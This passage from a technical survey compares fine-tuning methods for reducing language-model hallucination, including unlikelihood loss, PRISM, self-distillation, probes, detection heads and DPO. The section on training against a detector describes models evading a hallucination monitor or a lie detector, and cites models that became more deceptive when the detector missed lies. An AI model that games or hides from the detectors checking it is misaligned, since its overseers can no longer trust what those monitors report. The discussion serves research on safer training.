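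Gradient ascent has the same strength, 1 − p, as a score-function update on a sampled error. But when training samples from the model, the error appears only a fraction p of the time, so the average update shrinks toward zero as the error becomes rare. Fixed text contains the error on every pass, so gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability even when the model would rarely write it.

Developers apply the unlikelihood loss to each token rather than to the whole response at once. If a response has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the probability of the whole is about 0.000014, so a loss on the whole response would have a negligible gradient. When only the response as a whole is labelled, the token-level loss also penalises harmless tokens.

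The loss does not specify what the model should write instead. The gradient on any other token k is −p·p_k/(1 − p), so the alternatives that are already likely get the largest boost. The table shows the effect of a single step of size 1 on a model that has to give the year of the dissertation from the first section, when the annotator has labelled only "2002" as wrong.

| Year | Start | After unlikelihood on "2002" | After unlikelihood on "2002" and cross-entropy on "2001" |
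|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (labelled wrong) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 1999 (wrong, no label) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 2001 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Unlikelihood alone replaces one wrong year with another. Adding cross-entropy on the correct year, "2001", helps, but the wrong year "1999" still gains probability at first. The gradient analysis by Welleck and colleagues explains this. When both terms have equal weight, the logits of all tokens other than the correct and penalised ones rise while the penalised token's probability is above 0.5. Once it drops below 0.5, those logits fall, and further steps favour "2001".

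Welleck and colleagues designed the loss to stop repetition. The same year, in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied it to contradictions, a kind of closed-domain hallucination in which a speaker denies something already said in the conversation. They used sentence pairs labeled as entailing, neutral or contradictory based on crowdworkers' annotations. They trained a chatbot with cross-entropy on the first two kinds and with the unlikelihood loss on about 110,000 contradictions, penalizing every token of the contradictory sentence.

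Before this training, the model assigned contradictions a lower perplexity than neutral replies (12.5 against 36.7). Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a contradiction often repeats most of the words of the sentence it contradicts. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9 and that of neutral replies to 39.4. The model then ranked a neutral reply above a contradiction 78% of the time, up from 18%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. In a harder test with full conversations, the model ranked the neutral reply higher 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%.

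These effects are large and the drawbacks are small, but Li and colleagues measured them on sentences they supplied from the same dataset as the training pairs. They did not count how often the chatbot contradicted itself in its own replies, and a model that ranks two given sentences correctly can still write a third that is wrong.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A more cautious option is loss masking, which sets the loss to zero on tokens that the evidence does not support and trains on the rest as usual. Cross-entropy would push the logit of such a token up with strength 1 − p, and unlikelihood would push it down with strength p. Masking does neither, so a model that already assigns a high probability to "2002" will continue to do so.

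The model also still learns the words around a masked error. If a response reads "He completed it in 2002" and the developer masks only the false year, the model still learns to write "He completed it in", and it must then produce some year. That is a problem if, as Naboulsi's results suggest, much of the harm in fine-tuning comes from imitating the form of a well-sourced answer. The masked year also stays in the context for predicting later tokens, so the model is trained to continue from a false statement.

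Loss truncation discards the examples on which the model's loss is highest during training, so it needs no labels. The theory is that content with no basis in the prompt is hard to predict. But true facts that are new to the model also have a high loss, so the method can discard them and keep popular misconceptions, which have a low loss.

Other methods discard whole training examples based on what the model seems to know. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) tested one such filter, NOVA, as a baseline. NOVA samples ten answers to each training prompt, checks how well they agree with one another and with the target response, and keeps the examples that seem familiar to the model. It raised the average score on three factual tests by 0.3 and 1.9 points on two Qwen3 models, but lowered it by 4.3 points, from 71.5 to 67.2, on Llama 3.1 8B.

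A developer can also increase the loss on tokens that matter most for factual accuracy. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 7B to recall a relevant fact before answering a question. They multiplied the loss by 1.1 on names in that fact and on tokens central to the model's attention pattern. All the training text was correct, so the method reinforced true statements but did not penalise false ones.

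The effect was small. Accuracy at picking the true continuation of a passage rose from 72.2% to 74.9% on news and from 58.7% to 61.1% on Wikipedia text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of questions where the model preferred the best answer went from 24.6% to 24.5%. Both tests compare the probabilities of given texts, so they show little about what the model writes. PRISM also treats fact-bearing tokens differently from the rest, but it adds a penalty.

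### PRISM

PRISM starts from ordinary training responses, in this case 265,568 written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. A preprocessing program splits each response into sentences, extracts the individual facts and marks the tokens that state them. Each sentence has a risk score r between 0 and 1, where 1 means the evidence does not support it. If a sentence relies on an earlier one, it takes the higher of the two scores, because a conclusion is doubtful if the claim behind it is. Xu and colleagues describe the scores as coarse and do not report checking them against human judgement.

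The penalty is the unlikelihood loss again. At a fact token with probability p, it is

λ · r · (−log(1 − p))

The penalty is zero except on fact tokens that pass two tests, which Xu and colleagues call gates. First, the token must be the model's most probable next token, since a token the model would not choose needs no correction. Second, it must remain the most probable after a hypothetical cut that reduces its probability from p to p(1 − r) and raises the other tokens' probabilities in proportion, so that the total is still 1.

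The second gate removes the penalty from the riskiest statements, so they get ordinary cross-entropy training, as if they were true. At r = 1, the cut would reduce the token's probability to zero, so the gate closes. It can also close at lower risk scores. If the model gives "2002" a probability of 0.90 and the next most likely token 0.05, the gate is open only up to a risk score of about 0.63. If one other token holds the remaining 0.10, the limit drops to 0.44.

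Xu and colleagues justify the gate by arguing that a stronger push would train the model towards a different continuation, which might not fit the rest of the response. The "1999" example shows that this is a real danger. But if the scores are reliable, masking the worst tokens would make more sense than continuing to train the model on them.

PRISM also differs from the dialogue method in penalising the very token that cross-entropy is raising. For one token, the combined loss is −log p − λr log(1 − p), which has its minimum at

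p = 1 / (1 + λr)

With λ = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues chose, and r = 0.5, this gives 0.95. (The calculation ignores that the two terms are averaged over different numbers of tokens.) The penalty therefore caps the model's confidence. It moves a little probability from the risky token, mainly to the model's next-best guesses, but a model that always picks the most probable token would still write "2002". Any improvement in its answers has to come indirectly, from learning to be less certain about statements of that kind.

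Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with and without the penalty, each for one pass through the data. Their factual average combines three tests. One uses a detector to score whether a reference text supports what the model wrote. The other two, PopQA and TriviaQA, measure the accuracy of short answers based on five retrieved passages. The general average covers knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

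| Base model | Detector's support score | Factual average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5 → 95.0 | 74.0 → 74.5 | 75.4 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 → 95.1 | 73.0 → 75.7 | 73.9 → 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 → 89.8 | 71.5 → 72.9 | 47.3 → 48.0 |

All nine figures improved, though several of the gains are hard to trust. Only the support score measures hallucination directly, and it improved by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Accuracy on PopQA and TriviaQA counts an abstention as a wrong answer. The rise in the general average for Qwen3-8B comes mostly from the instruction-following test, IFEval, which rose from 45.7 to 61.9. Two rival methods, including NOVA, scored 61.0 on it, so the ordinary fine-tuning run may have turned out badly. On Llama, knowledge and instruction-following each fell by almost 3 points, while programming rose by 7.

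The test of different penalty weights on Qwen3-4B raises the same doubt. The IFEval score was 60.8 with no penalty, 53.4 at λ = 0.01, 63.4 at λ = 0.1 and 51.8 at λ = 0.5. A penalty ten times weaker than the chosen one is unlikely to make the score ten points worse. The score probably varies by several points between training runs, so the choice of λ from these results is partly due to luck. The factual average stayed between 73.7 and 74.5 across the five settings, with no steady trend. Xu and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off in which a heavier penalty reduces general ability. The highest settings do score below ordinary fine-tuning, but so does the lightest penalty.

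Without the gated penalty, the factual average was 73.8, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the penalty to all tokens, instead of only those that state facts, hardly changed the factual average (74.3) but lowered the general average from 77.1 to 73.0. Restricting a penalty to the tokens that state facts may therefore protect other abilities, although most of that drop again comes from IFEval.

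### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on a response can do harm even if the response is entirely true. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied what happens to a model's existing knowledge when fine-tuning teaches it new facts. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

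The experiment follows a 2024 design by Gekhman and colleagues. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered short questions, such as the capital of a country, 20 times each, with different worked examples in the prompt each time. A fact counted as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. The training set had 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Other known facts were kept out of training, so accuracy on them shows how much the model has forgotten.

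In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format and got 93% of the held-out questions right. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell to 78%. A second model, trained only on known facts, stayed at about 96%, so the drop was caused by learning the new facts, not by fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss with self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts, freeze a copy as the "teacher", and continue on the full training set with

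L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · τ² · mean over tokens of KL( softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_θ/τ) )

Here z are the logits, λ is 1 and the temperature τ is 0.5. The extra term penalizes the model for diverging from a frozen copy, like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but it needs no sampling because it compares the two models at each token of the training text.

| Training | New facts correct | Held-out known facts correct |
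|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the score thus fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, though the model scored about one point lower on the new facts. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, did best among the four methods that Kaplan and colleagues tested for restricting the weights themselves. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, prevented forgetting because the model learned almost none of the new facts. That suits a developer who wants to teach only a format. On two larger models, the researchers had to update only one type of matrix within the attention layers to get the same protection.

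A model can still learn new facts under a penalty for drifting from the teacher. At τ = 1, the loss for a single token is lowest when the model's probabilities equal (label + λ × teacher)/(1 + λ), where the label is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. If the teacher gives a new answer a probability of 0.02 and λ = 1, the model's probability for that answer at the minimum is 0.51. At τ = 0.5 and with a single rival answer, it is about 0.63. Either probability makes the new answer the most probable one, whereas cross-entropy alone would keep pushing it towards 1. In the experiments, the model forgot more when λ was 0.1 or 0.5, and a λ of 1.5 delayed the learning of new facts.

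The results also depend on which copy of the model is used as the teacher. A copy taken before any fine-tuning gave the worst results, probably because it had not yet learned the format and held the model back. After the first epoch, later copies preserved less because they had begun to forget.

#### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might be running out of capacity. It might be learning to answer whether or not it knows the answer, as some researchers have proposed. Or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones.

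To separate these explanations, researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had plausible names such as "Bergadena", assembled from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After training on a million invented places, its accuracy on real ones had dropped by 39 points with the plausible names and by at most 4 with the codes. Lack of capacity or a habit of answering would have caused similar losses in both cases. With 10,000 invented places, the loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for names with one or two fragments replaced by code, and 10.3 for plausible names. The loss was larger for names that were more similar to real cities inside the untrained model.

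A simple model of memory accounts for this ordering. Let a vector k represent each place and a vector u each country. Teaching the model that a new place lies in country a changes the score of country y for an old place by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the country vectors, weighted by the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. "Bergadena" overlaps strongly with Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. A code overlaps with Milan much less. The formula also suggests why penalties on the size of weight changes work poorly, since they treat a harmful change and a harmless one of equal size alike. Restricting self-distillation to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as using the whole vocabulary, while 76 random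 tokens gave no benefit. The useful part of the penalty is therefore the part that protects the balance between plausible answers.

The invented-name experiment is strong evidence for interference in this setting, since only the names differed between conditions. But the setting is narrow, with short factual questions and many epochs of training. In a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on facts the model had known was 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% after self-distillation, and an automatic judge rated the answers about equally good. The test had only 229 questions, so the two methods differed by 13 correct answers. The model answered about six fewer questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning than before it.

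Self-distillation needs no judge to label anything, so no judge's mistakes enter the loss. But without a judge to identify errors, the penalty preserves the teacher's errors along with its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues distinguish the forgetting they study from hallucinations about facts the model never learned, and their remedy does not train the model to abstain when asked about those facts.

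### Noise as a regulariser

Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, start from a different assumption, that hallucinations come from fragile predictions. Their method, NoiseFiT, adds random noise to the model's internal activations during fine-tuning, usually in three layers. It chooses the layers whose activations the noise disturbs least or most, and adds more noise where the model is uncertain. The loss is

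0.5 · cross-entropy + 0.5 · KL(clean ‖ noisy) + 0.1 · KL(noisy₁ ‖ noisy₂)

The middle term penalizes differences between predictions made with and without noise, and the last penalizes differences between predictions made under two separate draws of noise. Neither depends on whether the prediction is true. If the model answers "2002" with near certainty in every pass, both terms are close to zero. The method could at best remove errors that change when the model is slightly disturbed, and would not correct the confident errors on which unlikelihood acts most strongly.

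The evidence for it is weak. Khadangi and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 832 simple questions and answers written by Grok 3, and had Grok 3 grade the answers to 208 more. On Mistral 7B, the score rose from 93.3% to 100% for causes of disease and from 81.2% to 88.2% for scientific discoveries, but it fell below the original model's on animals and on the subjects of paintings. The 208 test questions cover 17 categories, an average of about twelve each, so one or two answers could account for such changes. On six general benchmarks, some noise settings beat ordinary fine-tuning and others did worse. The paper lists 20 noise settings for Mistral alone, and the best of 20 would probably beat the baseline on some test even if the noise had no effect.

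### Errors missing from the training text

All these losses use a fixed training text. PRISM's risk scores, for example, apply to sentences that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. The first gate keeps only the tokens that the trained model would also choose, but it checks this with DeepSeek-V3's text as the context. When the model later generates its own text, a first mistake can create a context that the training text never contained, and none of these penalties has trained the model to continue from there.

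Welleck and colleagues' second loss fills this gap for repetition because it applies to text the model generates. Fewer than 1,500 updates with it reduced repetition substantially. A short program can find a repeated phrase, but finding a false date in newly generated text requires a judge with access to evidence.

Self-distillation avoids the need for a judge but has a similar limitation. It compares the model with its teacher only at tokens in the training text, so if the model starts to place Milan in Greece, the loss increases only when a training example mentions Milan. The penalty protected held-out facts in the experiments because the damage came from the training examples, where the extra term could limit it. Mistakes that arise in other ways, such as a guess about an obscure person, do not affect the loss. To penalise those, a developer has to generate text with the current model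 and needs a judge cheap enough to label it throughout training.

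## Can a detector that reads the model's internal states supply the penalty?

A language model represents each token at every layer as a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. A small classifier can turn these numbers into an estimated probability of hallucination with almost no extra computation. A developer could therefore score new text throughout training, which would be very expensive with a judge that searches the web for every claim.

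### Probes and detection heads

Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the hidden state hᵢ at token i and passes it through the logistic function σ:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Only the weights w and the constant b need training. *Grounding Probes* (2026) argues that a linear probe can recover only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself. High accuracy from a linear probe is therefore better evidence that the model represents the difference between supported and unsupported text.

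In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. A language model with web search labelled each item true or false, and every token in the item was given that label. But in "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Part of the loss therefore uses only the highest-scoring token in each item, so the probe has to give a high score to just one token in a false item but low scores to all the tokens in a true one.

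On answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning that a random hallucinated item had an 87% chance of scoring higher than a random supported one. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. A developer could use the probe without further training by stopping an answer when the score gets too high. But Obeso and colleagues found that this reduced hallucination meaningfully only when it also eliminated about half the correct answers.

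A detection head is a classifier that developers train together with the model. Training also updates the weights, usually LoRA adapters, that produce the hidden states the classifier reads. Updating these weights raised the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B to 0.90. The same hidden states also determine the next token, so the training can change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues treated this as a side effect and limited it with a KL penalty. On Llama 3.1 8B, one setting kept the AUC at 0.89 with a KL divergence of only 0.005 from the original model.

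### RAGognizer

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) used a detection head to change what the model writes. They studied closed-domain hallucination in question answering with retrieved passages. Their questions are about Wikipedia facts with references dated after 23 May 2024, so the models that wrote the training responses could not have learned them in pretraining. The passages contain the answer in half of the prompts. In the rest, they cover similar topics without giving the answer, so the model should decline to answer.

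Two Llama and two Mistral models each answered all 4,623 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the tokens that the passages did not support. The detection head is a three-layer neural network attached to the model's middle layer. It shares a training objective with the language model:

L = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) + λ · Σₜ BCE(p̂ₜ, yₜ)

BCE(p̂, y) = − y log p̂ − (1 − y) log(1 − p̂)

Here yₜ is the hallucination label of token t, p̂ₜ is the head's estimate, and λ is 1. Both sums run over the tokens of the response. Both terms train the LoRA adapters, but the detection term trains only those in the layers that feed the head.

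The second term of the objective penalises failing to detect a hallucination, not producing one, even though the objective resembles the general formula for a hallucination penalty. For a training response that contains the false year "2002", labelled 1, the table compares the detection loss with the unlikelihood loss from the previous section.

| Model's probability of writing "2002" | Head's estimate | Detection loss | Unlikelihood loss |
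|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.01 |

A model could hallucinate in every answer and still have a detection loss near zero, as long as its detection head flagged each error. The loss can therefore affect the answers only indirectly. For example, training may make the middle layer separate supported from unsupported content more clearly, and later layers may then use that difference to choose the next token.

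The answers did change a great deal. The hallucination rates below are per response. The ideal rejection rate is 50%, because half of the prompts have no answer in the passages. The "golden answers" column shows ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, without a detection head.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With detection head | With golden answers | Qwen3-4B | With detection head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
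| Hallucination rate | 56.98% | 13.29% | 43.83% | 5.57% | 3.59% |
| – answerable prompts | 43.02% | 15.53% | 60.89% | 8.25% | 5.50% |
| – unanswerable prompts | 70.94% | 11.06% | 26.78% | 2.89% | 1.69% |
| Prompts rejected | 23.04% | 45.21% | 66.63% | 45.17% | 46.79% |

Training with the detection head made Llama-2 refuse more selectively. Ridder and colleagues report each model's rejection rate and how often it correctly chose between answering and refusing. Together, these figures imply that Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 36% to 87% on unanswerable prompts and fell from 10% to 4% on answerable ones. About two thirds of the fall in hallucination came from the unanswerable prompts, so better refusals still account for much of the improvement.

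The same calculation suggests that the golden-answers model refused 58% of answerable prompts and attempted only 42%. Yet the table lists its hallucination rate on answerable prompts as 61%, so many of those hallucinations must be refusals. Presumably these refusals count as hallucinations because they falsely claim that the passages lack the answer.

#### What could explain the fall

Ridder and colleagues attribute the improvement to hidden states that distinguish hallucinated from supported tokens more clearly. On Llama-2, the AUC for this distinction at the middle layer rose from 78.9% to 89.6%, and training on golden answers gave no such gain. But good separation does not by itself change what a model writes. Obeso and colleagues detected hallucinations accurately when they trained with their KL penalty, although the model's output had hardly changed.

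The training text could also explain the result. The four models wrote the responses that carry the hallucination labels, and both losses are computed on the same response tokens. The cross-entropy term therefore appears to have trained Llama-2 to imitate a mixture of its own responses and those of three other models. If the other models refused more appropriately, Llama-2 could have learned to do so by imitating them. The comparison with training on golden answers does not rule this out, because that run changed the text as well as the loss. A run on the labelled responses with λ = 0 would have separated the two effects, but the comparison does not include one.

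The paper also does not specify whether the cross-entropy loss skipped the hallucinated tokens. If it did, part of the gain could come from this masking. If it did not, the cross-entropy loss trained the model to write the same tokens that the other half of the objective trained the detector to flag.

The Qwen result is some evidence that imitation does not fully explain the drop in hallucinations. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the labelled responses. Llama-2 wrote a quarter of them, and if it hallucinated as often there as in the test, at least 14% of all labelled responses contain a hallucination. Qwen's rate before training was under 6%. If Ridder and colleagues trained Qwen on the full mixture without masking, imitation alone should have raised that rate, but it fell by two points. Obeso and colleagues also noticed that some models admitted uncertainty more readily after training with a detection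 head and little regularisation, though they call this anecdotal.

The test prompts came from the same pipeline as the training prompts, and Ridder and colleagues did not monitor other benchmarks. Their results therefore do not show whether the training damaged abilities such as mathematics or programming, or how the effect depends on λ.

### Correcting token probabilities

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HADEMIF*, use two small networks to adjust the model's token probabilities directly. One is a decision tree that they train by gradient descent. It takes statistics such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, the gap between the two most probable tokens and the agreement between three sampled responses. Its output Hₒ is an estimated probability that the prediction is hallucinated. The other network reads the hidden state and gives every token v in the vocabulary a score Hₛ(v).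 If p(v) is the model's original probability, the corrected one is

p̂(v) = p(v) · Hₛ(v)^(−Hₒ) / Σ_k p(k) · Hₛ(k)^(−Hₒ)

A token with a high score loses probability to tokens with lower scores. Hₒ controls the size of this correction, and at Hₒ = 0 the probabilities stay the same. The next table applies the formula to an invented example where the correct year is 2001.

| Year | Original probability | Hₛ | Corrected, Hₒ = 0.5 | Corrected, Hₒ = 1 |
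|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 1999 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2001 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The method needs no hallucination labels because Zhou and colleagues train everything with cross-entropy on reference answers, using the corrected probabilities in place of the original ones. They first train only the two detectors, then alternate between updating the language model and updating the detectors, keeping the other fixed each time.

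The loss contains no hallucination label, so Hₒ can take whatever value makes the reference tokens more probable, and calling it a probability of hallucination is an interpretation. The objective also has no separate penalty for false statements, so there is no λ to set its weight. The detectors may also correct errors that the model would otherwise learn to avoid. If the correction is treated as a constant, the gradient on the logit of the correct token is p̂ − 1. In the table, its size falls from 0.90 without the correction to 0.57 at Hₒ = 1, so the model gets a weaker training signal to learn the right year itself. A developer would then have to keep the detectors running after training.

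On five short-answer datasets, the average gap between Llama-2 7B's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.118 to 0.058. Accuracy on the half of the answers with the highest confidence rose from 45.1% to 54.1%, but the gain varied by dataset. Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 65.3% on WikiQA and barely changed on TriviaQA, from 50.0% to 50.1%. For whole paragraphs, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from 0.107 to 0.096.

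Accuracy on the most confident half can rise when the model ranks its answers better, even if every answer stays the same, so these figures are not hallucination rates. Better confidence scores would help a system decide when to abstain, but they do not show that the model writes fewer false statements.

### Subtracting the detector's score from the reward

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, use an explicit penalty. Their reward for an answer is

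R = α · F1 − λ · H

F1 measures the overlap between the answer and a reference, and H is a detector's estimate of hallucination risk. Training uses a version of PPO, so no gradient has to pass through the detector.

The detector reads attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Jia and colleagues selected heads whose outputs consistently differed in size between true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. For each answer, the detector takes the average size of each selected head's output vector. The researchers trained a small network on these averages and then froze it. On held-out TruthfulQA answers, it reached an AUC of only 0.76.

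The trained system nevertheless had a lower hallucination rate than the best rival on RAGTruth, a closed-domain test. With Qwen3-8B, 21.24% of its answers contained unsupported claims, against 31.98% of the rival's. The rates were 24.65% and 30.27% with Llama 3 8B, and 27.69% and 31.03% with Llama 2 13B. It's unclear how much of this difference the penalty caused. Jia and colleagues reported that removing the detector from the Qwen system lowered average F1 by 2.59 points, but they didn't report the hallucination rate without it. The rival system may also differ in other ways.

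The open-domain errors used to train the detector also differ from the closed-domain errors counted in RAGTruth. Jia and colleagues motivate their method with an answer that correctly dates the Eiffel Tower to 1889 and then adds the number of its rivets, which the passage doesn't mention. If the number is right, a detector of falsehood should not flag it. The penalty may work by discouraging extra detail in general, which an ablation reporting hallucination rates and answer lengths could test.

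### Features as Rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, train a model to repair its own errors, with probes in place of a judge that searches the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims and attempted corrections, and the probes learned to predict its verdicts. The model they trained was Gemma-3-12B-IT. Each of its answers goes through four steps:

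1. A localisation probe finds the separate claims in the answer.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is hallucinated.
3. If that probability is high, the model sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a reply.
4. One of two further probes, for retractions or for corrections, scores the reply.

The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings, for legibility and for staying on topic. An extra term keeps corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40, since retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the reply, and the probes read that copy's activations rather than those of the model being trained.

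The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinated claims than the original model. Out of every 100 such claims, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less, even without the probes running | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer reduce hallucination in the text that follows | 35 |
| Corrections repair the claims they address | 13 |

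Only the first row shows a change in what the model writes unaided. This is less surprising given that the reward favors good repairs and has no term for avoiding the original error. The other 48 claims depend on running the probes after training. The figures also assume that the system generates 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and uses the probes to help choose among them. Without reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a total reduction of roughly 31% with the monitoring probes and corrections placed in context.

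The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so the 10-point gain does not come from saying less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and rated the trained model's better in 50.9%. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, but MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. With corrections placed in context, claims per answer fell to 59.1, so some of the larger reduction in that setting does come with fewer claims.

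The system is limited because the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model corrected or retracted only 58% of those. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the reward for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search. They used largely the same Gemini set-up to label the probes' training data and to grade the final answers. They audited Gemini's verdicts by hand, but any remaining errors would affect both the training and the test.

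### Does training against a detector ruin it?

A common objection to such rewards is that the model will learn to evade the detector, as in the earlier example with invented citations. The detector would then also be useless for monitoring the finished model. For a detector that reads the trained model's own activations, there are two routes to a lower score. Write a_θ(y) for the activations when the model reads response y, and d for the detector. The gradient of the average score is

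∇E[d(a_θ(y))] = E[d(a_θ(y)) ∇log p_θ(y)] + E[∇_θ d(a_θ(y))]

The first term changes which responses the model writes. The second term changes the activations for a given response, so a false sentence could get a lower score even if its wording stays the same. Backpropagation through the detector uses the second term directly. Policy-gradient training leaves it out, but the activations can still drift as the weights change.

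If a frozen copy of the model reads the text, its activations depend only on the text, and the second term is zero. A separate observer model, such as the one that *Grounding Probes* uses for detection, would have the same advantage but would require running another model. The first route is still available in both cases, so the trained model can still learn to produce false text that the frozen reader scores as sound.

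RAGognizer largely avoids the problem because its detection loss falls when the head becomes more accurate, so the model gains nothing by hiding errors.

Prasad and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for the frozen reader. After training, they used the reward probes to select repairs, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. Gemini judged the selected repairs about equally successful in both cases. The share of successful repairs had also risen during training, so in this experiment the model learned the task rather than how to evade the probes. But they tested only one model over 360 training steps, and they consider it plausible that longer optimisation would change the result.

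Research on lie detectors gives more reason for caution, although lying differs from hallucinating. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that detectors can do much worse on lies that researchers trained into a model than on lies they requested in a prompt, even though those models weren't trained against the detectors. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), researchers trained models against a detector. Models trained with GRPO became far more deceptive when the detector missed more lies, while the increase with DPO was much smaller.

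## Can pairs of better and worse answers replace the penalty?

A developer who has labelled several answers to the same question can train the model to prefer the sound ones without adding a penalty term to the loss. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Any judge can label the pairs, and the model doesn't need to generate new text during training. But DPO controls only how probable the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely while a third answer, possibly also false, becomes more likely.

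### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximise the expected reward r minus β times the KL penalty. The best possible model under that objective has a known form:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

If the reward is −λ for a hallucinated answer and 0 for any other, this model divides the odds of every hallucinated answer against every sound one by exp(λ/β). Nobody can compute it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solve the equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(p*/p_ref) + β log Z. They assume that a judge prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), a rule called the Bradley–Terry model. The two Z terms cancel in the difference, leaving a loss that a program can compute:

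L_DPO = −log σ(β · m)

m = log [p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − log [p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)]

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one, and p_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken just before this training. The judge's verdict decides only which answer is y_w and which is y_l. The gradient therefore passes through the model's log-probabilities and never through the judge:

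∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−βm) · [∇log p_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log p_θ(y_l | x)]

The factor σ(−βm) starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to favour the chosen answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without it can cause the model to degenerate.

Hallucination labels fit the Bradley–Terry model badly. The model estimates the reward gap between two answers from how often the worse one is preferred, but 0-or-1 labels always rank the sound answer first. The loss can then keep falling as the gap grows without limit, so no finite penalty weight λ corresponds to that gap. In practice, β, the learning rate and the number of training steps determine the strength of the penalty.

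### How both answers can lose probability

In the dissertation example, "2001" is now the chosen year and "2002" the rejected one. "1999" is also wrong but appears in no pair. The table shows two invented outcomes of training with β = 1.

| | Start | Each year has its own logit | "1999" moves with "2001" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 (chosen) | 0.100 | 0.356 | 0.039 |
| 2002 (rejected) | 0.600 | 0.267 | 0.029 |
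| 1999 (wrong, in no pair) | 0.300 | 0.377 | 0.932 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

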